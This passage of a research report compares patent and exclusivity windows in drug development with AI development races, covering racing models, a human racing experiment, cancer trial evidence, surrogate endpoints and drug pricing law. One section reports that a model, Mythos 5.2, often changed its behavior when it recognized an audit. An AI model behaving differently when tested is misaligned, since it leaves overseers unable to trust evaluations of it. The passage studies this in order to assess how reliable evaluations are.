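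Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is constant once capability is ahead of safety. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium because at least one firm would do better by changing its plan. Between these values, always racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

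Developers also have models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new capability becomes public and produces profits and risk. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. A safe pace therefore lasts in the middle range of risk only if the lag is short enough.

The maximum lag in Fudenberg and Koh's formula depends partly on the risk of disaster. Suppose safety improves at half the firms' top speed and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. A year at top speed multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.7 and divides its rival's by 2.6. The maximum lag is then about seven months if the risk of disaster is 5 percent a year, and about 19 months if the risk is 10 percent.

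Longer testing before release has the drawback of keeping a new model hidden from rivals for longer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow a company's internal progress, so that rivals can learn about it before a release.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each firm would like to be the second to stop, so this is also a waiting game, but here waiting prolongs the race. If the delay is too long, both firms may keep going until disaster is certain.

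Faster news doesn't always help. In one example with a very high risk of disaster, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If time is measured in years and the news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the two firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting for proof is so dangerous. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so both keep racing. If it is shorter than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

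By contrast, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race competed only once. They could use what they learned about rivals to cut safety, but they could not reward a rival's caution in a later round.

### What these models imply about short windows

None of these models directly varies how long a firm's exclusive returns last.

| Model | What firms choose | How long exclusive returns last |
|---|---|---|
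| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety level | Implied in a single prize |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed and for safety | Implied in the value of reaching AGI first |
| Qi | Release date | Permanent market share |
| Gan | Computing power for capability research | Implied in a single prize |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Development speed | No fixed end, but a rival's progress erodes them |
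| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop | No fixed end, but a rival's progress erodes them |

The simplest way to model a shorter window is to make the prize smaller, which slows the race. When Gan halves the prize's share of the labs' gains, the labs cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. In the extreme case, every lab publishes its findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that if labs published after a delay, part of the race would return, since each lab would keep its head start until it published.

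Qi argues, by contrast, that a leader will hurry to release if it expects a slower rival to release an open-weight model, because it wants to earn what it can before the free model arrives. The two results are compatible because Qi's leader has a lead that will end soon, while Gan's labs never have one to exploit. But Qi supports this result only with a verbal argument, and elsewhere in Qi's theoretical model, a smaller permanent advantage delays release.

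### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Participants played in pairs, with each person running a company. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one.

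In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

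The prize was so large that a little risk was nearly always worth taking. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player in the 90 percent group could win by half a step by choosing Unsafe just once, with a 10 percent chance of losing everything. This strategy had expected earnings of 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the latter two, and found no effect. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group after people behaved differently than the researchers had predicted.

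Across several unplanned analyses, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival had done so. In the planned statistical model, the increase was smaller and narrowly missed significance.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant in a similar version that left out participants' first-round choices.

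Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful. It also kept the prize fixed, so it can't show what a shorter window would do. An Unsafe choice could cost either player money but hurt nobody outside the pair, whereas a dangerous AI model can harm the public. The participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds, while a company has a board, has lawyers, and has billions of dollars at stake.

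The finding about copying a rival's choices may be the most relevant to firms, but it depends on seeing those choices, which participants did after every round. AI developers often learn how a rival tested its model only when the model comes out, and may have to guess until then.

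## Cancer drug trials and the fixed patent term

If a patent's term starts at invention, companies should prefer products they can test quickly. Cancer drugs are a good test of this, because the length of a cancer trial depends largely on how long the patients live. A company seeking approval for a cancer drug usually has to show that the drug extends life, so it has to wait until enough patients have died to compare those who took the drug with those who didn't.

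The two prostate cancer trials mentioned earlier show how much this matters. Cougar Biotechnology's trial enrolled men whose cancer had spread, about 20 percent of whom survive for five years. The researchers followed them for a median of 12.8 months, found that the drug added 3.9 months of life, and finished in 3 years. The National Cancer Institute's trial enrolled men with localized cancer, about 80 percent of whom survive for five years, so it followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years to finish.

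Companies may have avoided the second trial for reasons other than its length, so Budish and colleagues looked for the same pattern across all cancers.

### Trials and survival in 201 groups of patients

Neglected research is hard to measure because nobody knows how long it would have taken to test a drug that was never developed. Patients' survival times can be used to estimate this, and cancer registries record them for every kind of cancer, including those that no company is working on.

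Budish and colleagues divided patients by type of cancer and by how far it had spread at diagnosis. Sixty cancers are split into three stages (localized, regional and metastatic), prostate cancer is split into two, and 19 cancers are not split by stage, which makes 201 groups. They took each group's five-year survival rate from US patient records and used a National Cancer Institute registry to count the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. A trial open to several groups counts once for each. The groups averaged 945 trials over the period, with a range of 221 to 7,385.

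The totals by stage, which count each trial once per stage, show the basic pattern:

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials, 1973–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer | Poor, but not in the records | 17,679 |
| Metastatic cancer | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional cancer | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localized cancer | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | 523 |

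Dividing the number of trials for each stage of cancer by the years of life lost to that stage barely changes the pattern, which suggests that metastatic cancer doesn't attract more research just because it kills more of its patients.

Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate that is ten percentage points higher is associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. The figure is 11 percent after adjusting for the number of patients and 9 percent after adjusting for years of life lost. The relationship is similarly strong between stages of the same cancer and between different cancers at the same stage. It also holds without metastatic cancers, so it doesn't just reflect a special effort to help dying patients.

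Early cancers might attract less research because they offer fewer promising ideas for drugs, rather than because long trials put companies off. Even if long trials discourage research, some of the decline would be sensible, because society, like companies, prefers to get drugs sooner. Budish and colleagues tested for each problem separately.

### Blood cancers as a test of cause

The first test uses surrogate endpoints, early measurements that a regulator accepts in place of a later outcome such as survival. In leukemia, doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether a drug has produced remission, well before they know how long the patient will live. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted such measurements for leukemias and lymphomas. In a sample of 39 cancer drug approvals, 92 percent of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53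 percent of those for other cancers.

If long trials discourage research, surrogate endpoints should increase the number of trials most for cancers whose patients live a long time. When patients die quickly, a surrogate saves little time, so blood cancers and other cancers should attract similar numbers of trials.

The data fit both predictions. At equal survival rates, blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers. A ten-point rise in survival went with about 11 percent fewer trials for other cancers, but about 12 percent more for blood cancers. Among patients with the lowest survival rates, the two kinds of cancer had no detectable difference in the number of trials. This last result suggests that blood cancers don't have more trials simply because they are easier to study, since that should have led to more trials at every level of survival.

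Budish and colleagues point out that, in the same comparison, trials for blood cancers don't become scarcer as survival improves. This answers another objection, that people who expect to live for years may not want to join a trial.

The 112 percent figure falls to 78 percent after adjusting for the number of patients and to 59 percent after adjusting for years of life lost. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) describes it as extra private investment, but the figure counts trials from every kind of sponsor and doesn't measure spending. Some of the extra trials may also have replaced trials for other cancers. If so, giving every cancer a quick surrogate endpoint would raise the total number of trials by less than the comparison suggests.

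Blood cancers could also attract more trials for a reason that grows stronger with survival, which the check on short-lived patients would not detect. Surgeons can often remove a localized tumor but not leukemia, so long-lived leukemia patients may need drugs for years, while many patients with early tumors need few or none. Companies would then have a reason to run more leukemia trials even if every trial took equally long. Adjusting for the number of patients doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't account for how much each patient needs a drug.

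Even so, the blood cancer comparison is good evidence that shorter trials encourage research. Budish and colleagues use it to estimate that cutting the commercialization lag by one year raises research by 7 to 23 percent.

### Private and public funders

The second test is whether companies avoid long trials more than society would want. Budish and colleagues use public funders as a rough guide to what society wants, since a government agency doesn't need to earn its money back before a patent expires.

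Public funders and companies both ran fewer trials for patients who live longer, but the decline was steeper for companies. A ten-point rise in the survival rate was associated with 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and 13 percent fewer private ones. Budish and colleagues describe the relationship as about 35 percent larger for private trials, but they divided the difference by the private decline. Dividing by the public decline, which is the correct baseline for that comparison, gives about 50 percent.

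About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and essentially all had public funding. The longest private trial took 18.7 years, excluding six whose recorded dates are probably typing errors.

Comparing company trials with publicly funded ones is an imperfect way to measure how far companies depart from what society would choose. The comparison exaggerates the difference if agencies deliberately fill gaps that companies leave, and understates it if agencies mostly test new uses for drugs that companies have already developed, because their trials then follow private research. About half the trials also lack information on who paid. This would bias the result if the missing information varied with survival, but Budish and colleagues don't expect that it does.

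The statistician Barker argues in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* that the registry holds an unrepresentative selection of trials. The registry's help service told Barker that it included only trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute and that companies' contributions were voluntary. Barker prefers ClinicalTrials.gov, a larger US database in which the law requires sponsors to register most trials.

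An incomplete registry would distort the main result only if the missing trials were unevenly spread across patients with long and short survival. Barker doesn't test this or repeat the analysis with the other database. Some of the criticism also rests on misreadings, such as treating the average of 945 trials per group as a yearly total. Barker counted about 15,000 industry trials from 1999 to 2016, and only 2.3 percent concerned prevention, which fits the original finding.

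Barker's figures show that 81 percent of industry cancer trials in the larger database were in the early or middle phases of testing, which often last only months for any cancer. Budish and colleagues don't separate the phases, so they count a small early trial the same as a large final one. Their figures are therefore a better measure of which patients attract researchers' interest than of how much companies spend.

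### The six prevention drugs

Prevention trials are especially slow because researchers have to wait for healthy people to develop cancer. By 2011 the FDA had approved six drugs or types of vaccine to prevent cancer, and Budish and colleagues traced how each reached approval.

Publicly funded trials supported two of them, BCG for an early form of bladder cancer and tamoxifen for breast cancer prevention. Companies already sold tamoxifen to treat breast cancer when a public trial showed that it could also prevent the disease in women at high risk. The other four (diclofenac, celecoxib, Photofrin and the cervical cancer vaccines) relied on surrogate endpoints. The vaccine trials measured infection with human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, so the makers didn't have to wait for cancers to appear.

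The six cancer prevention drugs that companies had brought to market all relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. These six cases can't establish how many other drugs companies abandoned, but the vaccines among them show that companies will work on prevention when they can measure success quickly.

### How many years of life the missing research might have saved

Budish and colleagues also estimated what patients would have gained if every cancer had been as quick to study as blood cancers. The calculation has four steps:

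1. They used blood cancers to predict a group's five-year survival rate in 2003 from its rate in 1973.
2. They applied this relationship to other cancers. On average, it predicted a survival rate 13.2 percentage points higher than the real one.
3. In their data, moving from no chance of surviving five years to certainty adds 8.1 years of life. A gain of 13.2 points is therefore worth about 1.07 years per patient.
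4. They multiplied each group's gain by the number of Americans diagnosed in 2003, which gave a total of about 890,000 years of life.

If each year of life is valued at $100,000, the loss for patients diagnosed in that one year is $89 billion. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million years of life.

Even that wide range assumes that quicker trials explain all of the extra progress against blood cancers. Some evidence supports this assumption. Among cancers that were highly lethal in 1973, where surrogates would have saved little time, survival improved by similar amounts for blood cancers and other cancers. Better screening is an unlikely alternative explanation. Earlier detection can lengthen measured survival without delaying death, but screening grew most for breast and prostate cancer, so it should have narrowed the gap between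 blood cancers and other cancers. Differences in how much patients depend on drugs are harder to rule out, since an extra drug trial may do more good for leukemia than for a tumor that surgeons can remove.

Patients would gain from faster trials even if companies had the same priorities as society, so the total isn't an estimate of the harm caused by patents, either.

### What the study can't separate

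The fixed patent term and corporate impatience both make companies favor quick projects, and Budish and colleagues couldn't determine which matters more. They didn't compare drugs with longer and shorter patents. Williams (2019) wrote in *What inventions are we missing?*, a slide presentation of the work, that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents."

How much of the bias comes from patents rather than impatience matters for policy. Starting the patent clock at first sale would correct only the part that comes from patents, whereas subsidies and quicker measurements would help whatever the cause. The cause also affects what the study implies for other industries, since impatience could affect any company, while a fixed legal term affects only companies that rely on it. Changes in exclusivity law can test the effect of legal protection more directly.

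The study is also about which drugs companies test, not how thoroughly they test them, since the FDA decided what evidence they needed. The results are evidence that companies choose quicker projects, invest less, or both. The data can't separate the two because they don't show what companies did with the money they might have spent on longer trials. The data also provide no evidence that any company cut a required trial short. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong," given their incentives.

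### Do stronger patents lead to more research?

Studies of changes in national law have mostly failed to find that stronger patents encourage research, although they should if short protection discourages it. *A Survey of Empirical Evidence on Patents and Innovation* (Sampat, 2018) reviews two of the best-known studies. In one, Josh Lerner examined patent reforms in 60 countries between 1850 and 1999. To avoid confusing more patents with more innovation, he counted the patents that inventors from those countries filed in Britain, whose own law had not changed. Stronger protection in their home countries had no effect on that number.

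Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter studied a 1988 reform that broadened the scope of Japanese patents. Research spending rose by about 9 percent relative to firms' size, but the rise was smaller among firms that patented heavily, which should have gained the most. The result also depended on exactly when they assumed the reform took effect. They concluded that the reform had not increased innovation.

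These studies may miss a real effect. A small country's reform won't change much if its companies already invent for the world market, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Results for a whole economy can also hide a large effect in one industry. Sampat describes a 1973 British survey in which companies said how they would respond if they had to license their patents to competitors for modest royalties. They expected to cut research by 8 percent overall but by 64 percent in drugs. In a 1986 American survey by Edwin Mansfield, drug companies reported that they would not have developed 60 percent of their inventions without patents. Drug companies have an interest in giving such answers, but the contrast with other industries is large.

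Stronger patents can also discourage research by making it harder for others to build on an invention. If a study finds no overall change, two opposing effects may therefore be cancelling out.

The national studies are weak evidence against the cancer findings, because they cover all industries and the Japanese reform changed the scope of patents, not their length. But they make it unsafe to assume that a longer window produces more research outside the drug industry. The size of the effect is uncertain even in the drug industry. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, call the body of evidence on how research responds to patent length "surprisingly small."

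### Quicker measurements as a remedy

A good surrogate endpoint lets a company finish a trial sooner without learning less about whether its drug works. Heart disease is the best example. Most of the major drugs for preventing it, including statins, reached the market because they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, so their makers didn't have to wait for differences in heart attacks or deaths. The age-adjusted death rate from heart disease in the United States has halved since 1968, and researchers attribute much of the decline to these drugs.

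Companies could rely on those measurements because the Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project that followed people for decades, had identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks. Clinical trials then helped confirm that both were good surrogates. A company has little reason to pay for this research, since its competitors can use the results for free.

Getting a surrogate endpoint accepted can take years even when the data already exist. The Institute for Progress describes an effort to have the FDA accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. Researchers had measured bone density in trials for decades, but the effort took from 2013 to December 2025.

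The main difficulty is proving that a surrogate is valid. Regulators want evidence from several randomized trials that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome patients care about. It isn't enough for a measurement to be worse in sicker patients. Levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), for example, tend to be higher in men with more extensive prostate cancer. But as Budish and colleagues explain, PSA doesn't itself make the cancer progress, so a drug that lowers it may not help anyone live longer.

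A surrogate can pass this test for one disease and fail it for another. Progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, then withdrew that approval after further trials showed that the drug did not help patients live longer.

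In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced a protein called amyloid in the brain. Several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid didn't reliably slow mental decline. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned in protest, and the drug later left the market.

The FDA approved aducanumab through accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided it runs a further trial afterward. Science-Based Medicine's *The FDA's accelerated drug approval program is failing to protect cancer patients* describes a study in which later trials confirmed longer survival for only a fifth of the cancer drugs approved this way. Doctors prescribed the others without knowing whether they extended life, though they may have helped patients in ways those trials didn't measure.

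The time saved can also be modest. An analysis of 107 cancer drugs approved between 2006 and 2017, reported by the medical news site the limbic, found that using progression-free survival instead of overall survival would shorten a trial by an average of 11 months. That is far less than the 15-year difference between the two prostate cancer trials. Surrogates could save the most time in early disease and prevention, but confirming that a surrogate is valid would also take longest there.

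If the regulator accepts both, an invalid surrogate gives a company the same extra time on sale as a valid one. An invalid surrogate can therefore reduce how well a company tests a given drug, an effect the study of cancer trials couldn't detect. Budish and colleagues recommend surrogates using a model that assumes a perfect one, and they acknowledge that an invalid one could increase research without helping patients. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the value of treatments, has proposed that regulators distinguish more clearly between surrogates that are likely to predict a benefit and those that aren't, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026).

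### How AI evaluations compare

Drug companies use surrogates to avoid waiting for an outcome. AI developers can't observe the harm a model does to the public until the public is using it, so almost every test before release is a kind of surrogate.

Some of these tests closely resemble what they are meant to predict. Staff who look for jailbreaks do what an attacker would do after release. A test of whether a model can help a beginner make a known weapon is less direct, because it measures what the model makes possible, not whether anyone will try.

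Tests of how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm are harder to trust, because a model that recognizes a test may let that affect its choices, as Mythos 5.2 often did in Anthropic's audits. A patient's blood count, by contrast, doesn't change because a doctor is about to measure it. Training a model until it passes an audit could also improve its behavior in audits without improving it elsewhere, just as a drug might lower PSA without slowing the cancer.

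Developers could adopt the standard that regulators use for drugs, which would require showing, across many models, that changes that improve a test result also reduce harm after release. This is feasible for common problems such as faulty code, because developers can collect thousands of cases. It is much harder for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide a useful comparison. A test that worked for one generation of models could also fail for the next, just as progression-free survival predicts overall survival in colorectal cancer but not in breast cancer.

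A developer under pressure to release could safely replace a three-week audit with a three-day one if the shorter audit predicted harm equally well. Without evidence that it did, the developer couldn't know whether the shorter audit was a reliable proxy, like a blood count, or an unreliable one, like an amyloid scan.

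## Laws that lengthened or shortened drug exclusivity

Changes in exclusivity law can help separate the effect of patents from that of corporate impatience, which the cancer study couldn't do. They change how long a drug is protected without changing how patient its maker is. Protection also begins at different points under different laws, so a longer trial uses up protected time under some laws but not others.

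### Patent life restored for time spent in trials

The US Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 extends a drug's patent by half a year for every year the drug spends in clinical trials. The extension can't exceed five years or leave the drug with more than 14 years of patent life after approval (Gaessler and Wagner, 2019, *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*).

Suppose a company files a 20-year patent two years before its trials begin. Leaving out the time the regulator takes to review the results, the act works like this:

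| Years in trials | Patent left at approval | Extension | Protected years on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 12 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

If the trials last between four and eight years, another year of testing does not shorten the company's exclusivity. The company waits longer for its money, as it would if exclusivity began at launch, but it still gets 14 years of protected sales. Between eight and ten years, each extra year of trials shortens exclusivity by half a year. Beyond ten years, each extra year shortens it by a full year, as it would have without the act. The act therefore removes the penalty for many trials of ordinary length but keeps it for the slowest, such as trials of drugs to prevent cancer.

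Europe has a similar rule. A supplementary certificate can add up to five years to a drug patent, as long as protection after approval doesn't exceed 15 years. A drug that reaches the market five to ten years after its patent is filed gets the full 15 years, and a drug that takes longer gets less.

According to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Patent System Crimps Drug Innovation for Toughest Diseases* (2019), Erika Lietzan and Kristina Acri found that drugs still lose exclusivity to long development despite the years that Congress added back, which is the pattern expected from the table.

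It is much harder to tell whether the act changed how long companies test their drugs, because it also made copying easier. Generic companies could rely on the original maker's trial results if they showed that their product was similar, and the first to challenge a patent could earn 180 days without competition from other generics. A comparison of drug trials before and after 1984 would mix the effects of longer patents and faster copying.

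*Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, by Durvasula and Ouellette, describes four decades in which brand-name companies sharply increased the number of patents on each drug and generic companies kept challenging those patents in court. The average time a drug spent without generic competition barely changed, so the effects of the added patents and the challenges may have roughly offset each other.

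### Exclusivity that starts at approval

Regulatory exclusivity starts when a drug is approved and stops generic companies from using the original trial results to get a copy approved. A competitor could still run its own trials, but they usually cost too much to be worthwhile for a copy.

In the United States, this protection lasts five years for small-molecule drugs, simple chemicals that usually come as pills, and 12 years for biologics, large molecules typically made in living cells. Europe gives both kinds ten years, and an eleventh to some drugs that prove useful against another disease. Before November 2005, many European countries gave only six years.

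This clock starts at launch, so a longer trial doesn't shorten the protected period. In the table above, a drug that spent 15 years in trials had eight years of patent life left at launch. If it were a US biologic, it would get 12 years of exclusivity even after a sixteenth year of trials. If it were a pill, the five-year minimum would make no difference, because the patent would last longer.

The US government tried to get other countries to adopt long exclusivity periods in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. Several of them objected that this would raise drug prices. After the United States withdrew in 2017, the remaining eleven suspended those provisions.

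### Drugs that lost a patent during development

Gaessler and Wagner used the gap between patents and regulatory exclusivity to measure how companies respond to a shorter period of protection. Anyone can challenge a new European patent within nine months of its grant. If the challenge succeeds while the drug is still in development, the company can expect only regulatory exclusivity. It loses the years by which the patent would have outlasted that exclusivity.

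One study covered 920 drug candidates whose patents were challenged. Companies were testing many of them against several diseases, for a total of 2,788 projects. Among projects where every challenged patent survived, 36.5 percent led to an approved drug, compared with 29.5 percent where at least one patent failed.

That simple comparison could mislead, because a company may defend the patents on its most promising drugs more vigorously. Gaessler and Wagner therefore used differences in who decides each challenge. Each panel has three examiners, and in about 68 percent of cases one of them is the person who originally granted the patent. Whether that person takes part depends largely on which other experts are available, not on the drug. When the original examiner takes part, the panel is about five percentage points less likely to cancel or narrow the patent. This let the researchers estimate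 the effect of losing a patent for reasons unrelated to the drug's prospects.

In about 45 percent of projects, losing the patent wouldn't have shortened the protected period at all, because regulatory exclusivity would have lasted at least as long. The researchers could therefore check whether a loss that cost more years had a larger effect. For each year of exclusivity lost, they estimated these changes:

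| Projects | Chance of approval | Chance of entering the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| All | −3.5 points | −4.7 points |
| Patent decision before or during the first phase of human trials | −4.6 points | −6.1 points |
| Patent decision during later trials | −2.5 points (not significant) | −2.5 points (not significant) |
| Companies with large pipelines | −4.8 points | −5.8 points |
| Companies with small pipelines | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.6 points (not significant) |

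The overall chance of approval was 30.5 percent, so a fall of 3.5 points is a relative fall of about 11 percent. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 6.8 points. Gaessler and Wagner's later summary of their work, written before its journal publication, gives a relative fall of about 16 percent.

The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the effect differs between early and late losses, or between companies with many and few other projects. Early losses would plausibly matter more, because a company that has already paid for most of its trials has little left to save by stopping. A company with many other projects can also move its staff and money more easily.

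The study probably underestimates the effect, for three reasons. The researchers counted only the exclusivity lost in Europe, while companies sell most drugs worldwide. They treated narrowed patents as lost, although some may still have kept copies off the market. And challenged patents tend to cover valuable drugs, which companies are reluctant to abandon. The German Research Foundation, a public funder, supported the work.

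This is good evidence that shorter exclusivity causes companies to drop projects. The study didn't measure whether the surviving projects went faster. Losing a patent gives a company less reason to hurry, because its remaining protection starts at approval and another year of testing no longer uses up any of it.

Longer exclusivity doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect. *One product, many patents* (Gupta, 2023) studied companies that extend a drug's monopoly by holding several patents on it. The extra patents substantially delayed generic competition but increased new drug development only minimally, possibly because years added at the end of a monopoly are worth little, as in the earlier patent arithmetic.

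### Earlier price cuts for pills than for biologics

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 shortened the window by letting Medicare, the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over, negotiate lower prices for some of the drugs it spends most on. These drugs keep their patents, but their manufacturers earn less from them.

Medicare can select a small-molecule drug for price negotiation seven years after its first approval and a biologic after 11 years. The negotiated price takes effect about two years later, so small-molecule drugs have roughly nine years at full price and biologics roughly 13. Only drugs that cost Medicare more than $200 million a year are eligible, according to *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare*.

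Medicare's first ten negotiated drug prices took effect on January 1, 2026, according to KFF's *Key Facts About Medicare Drug Price Negotiation*. In November 2026, the government set prices for 13 more drugs that take effect in 2028. Drugs close to or past the end of their patents face steep cuts, Gardner (2026) reported in *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*. For those drugs, the Inflation Reduction Act may bring forward a revenue loss that generic competition would soon have caused. Earlier in November, Medicare's administrators wrote the negotiation process into permanent regulations despite repeated lawsuits from the industry, according to Kansteiner (2026) in *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*.

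Drug companies call the four-year difference the "pill penalty" and want both kinds of drug to have 13 years. An executive order of April 2025 asked the US health department to propose a change to the law (Perry, Barbieri and Fleisher, 2025, *Access Deferred Is Access Denied*). But by November 2026, drug-pricing reform had stalled in Congress, according to LaPointe (2026, *Republicans contend with lack of drug policy action, despite controlling Congress*).

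The clock starts only once, at the drug's first approval, so any use the company adds later gets only the time that remains. If a pill is approved for a second disease seven years after the first, the company has only about two years to sell it at full price for that use.

Later uses of a drug are especially important in cancer. Zheng, Patterson and Campbell (2025), in *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic*, cite earlier findings that 68 percent of company-funded cancer trials take place after a drug's first approval. Among recently approved small-molecule cancer drugs, 46 percent of the later uses were approved at least seven years after the first use.

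### Trials after the Inflation Reduction Act

The National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research organization that drug companies fund, has published three analyses of trials on approved drugs. All three report that companies started fewer trials after the law passed in August 2022. The latest, NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), compares the eight years before the law with the period to June 2025. The counts for cancer drugs below follow from the totals and percentages that NPC gives:

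| Trials on approved drugs | Started per month before | Started per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded, all diseases | 144.2 | 91.5 | −36.6% |
| Government-funded, all diseases | 18.7 | 13.4 | −28.3% |
| Company-funded, small-molecule cancer drugs | About 24 | About 14 | −40.7% |
| Company-funded, biologic cancer drugs | About 17 | About 11 | −36.3% |

Governments don't rely on drug profits, so government-funded trials should show what would have happened without the law. The number of these trials also fell by more than a quarter, so other causes probably explain much of the decline. Company trials fell only about 11 percent further than the government trend would predict.

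NPC puts more weight on a statistical model that allows for earlier trends. In that model, company trials dropped by 11.9 a month when the Inflation Reduction Act passed and then fell by an additional 1.4 every month. Government trials showed no significant change, but their numbers are small, so the estimates are imprecise. In the first of the three analyses in *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025), government trials immediately fell by an estimated 2.5 a month. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but it was about 14 percent of the earlier average, compared with 8 percent for company trials. The better evidence for an effect of the law is that company trials kept falling faster afterward, while government trials didn't.

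The selection of trials also exaggerates the decline, because NPC counted a trial only if the drug had won approval by March 2026. A drug in a 2015 trial had 11 years to win approval, while a drug in a 2025 trial had about a year, so some recent trials are missing only because their drugs have not been approved yet.

For the same eight years before the law, the monthly average of company trials rose from 135.8 in NPC's first analysis to 144.2 in its latest. The average since the law rose from 83.6 to 91.5, even though the latest analysis added ten months that should have lowered it if trials were still declining. Late additions to the trial database may explain part of the increase. This problem also affects government trials and both kinds of drug, so it distorts the overall decline more than the comparisons between groups.

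#### Pills compared with biologics

Since the law gives small-molecule drugs four fewer years at full price than biologics, it should discourage trials of small-molecule drugs more. NPC found that small-molecule cancer drugs lost 3.4 more trials a month than biologics did. Most of that gap arises because there were already more small-molecule trials. If both kinds had fallen by 36.3 percent, small molecules would still have lost about 2.4 more trials a month, so a steeper decline explains only about one trial a month of the gap.

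The gap was larger in the analysis by Zheng and colleagues that ended in August 2024. Small-molecule trials fell by 45.3 percent and biologic trials by 32.5 percent. When they compared only the year before the law with the latest year, to limit the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, small-molecule trials fell by 43.6 percent and biologic trials by a statistically insignificant 8.4 percent. These results support some effect of the pill penalty, but its estimated size depends heavily on the periods compared.

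#### No fall in the industry's total

So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University and colleagues counted all company-funded trials from 2015 to 2024, including trials of drugs that had never been approved. In an interview on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey*, Kang described the total as remarkably stable. It rose until 2021, fluctuated during the pandemic and then returned to about its earlier level.

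Companies started fewer trials after Medicare selected their drugs for price negotiation, while other companies didn't. Kang thinks selection removed the uncertainty about future revenue, so these companies could adjust their plans before the lower prices took effect. But Medicare selects old, successful drugs, and their makers may have been cutting back for other reasons, such as patents about to expire.

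NPC objects that counting every trial in the world can hide an effect on approved drugs, where the law should matter first. Both findings could be right if companies moved money from new uses of old drugs to new drugs, with little change in how much they invested overall. But NPC's results don't entirely agree with Kang's. In NPC's first analysis, trials fell by 42.7 percent at the 20 largest companies and by 35.7 percent at the others, most of which had no drug in the negotiations.

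Evidence on investment is also divided. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that found a 70 percent fall in total investment in small-molecule drugs. But in September 2024 the economist Rena Conti told a Senate committee that there was little evidence of a meaningful fall in venture capital for new drugs. *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments* quotes that testimony and a Congressional Budget Office forecast of about two fewer new drugs from 2023 to 2032, five fewer in the next decade and eight fewer in the one after.

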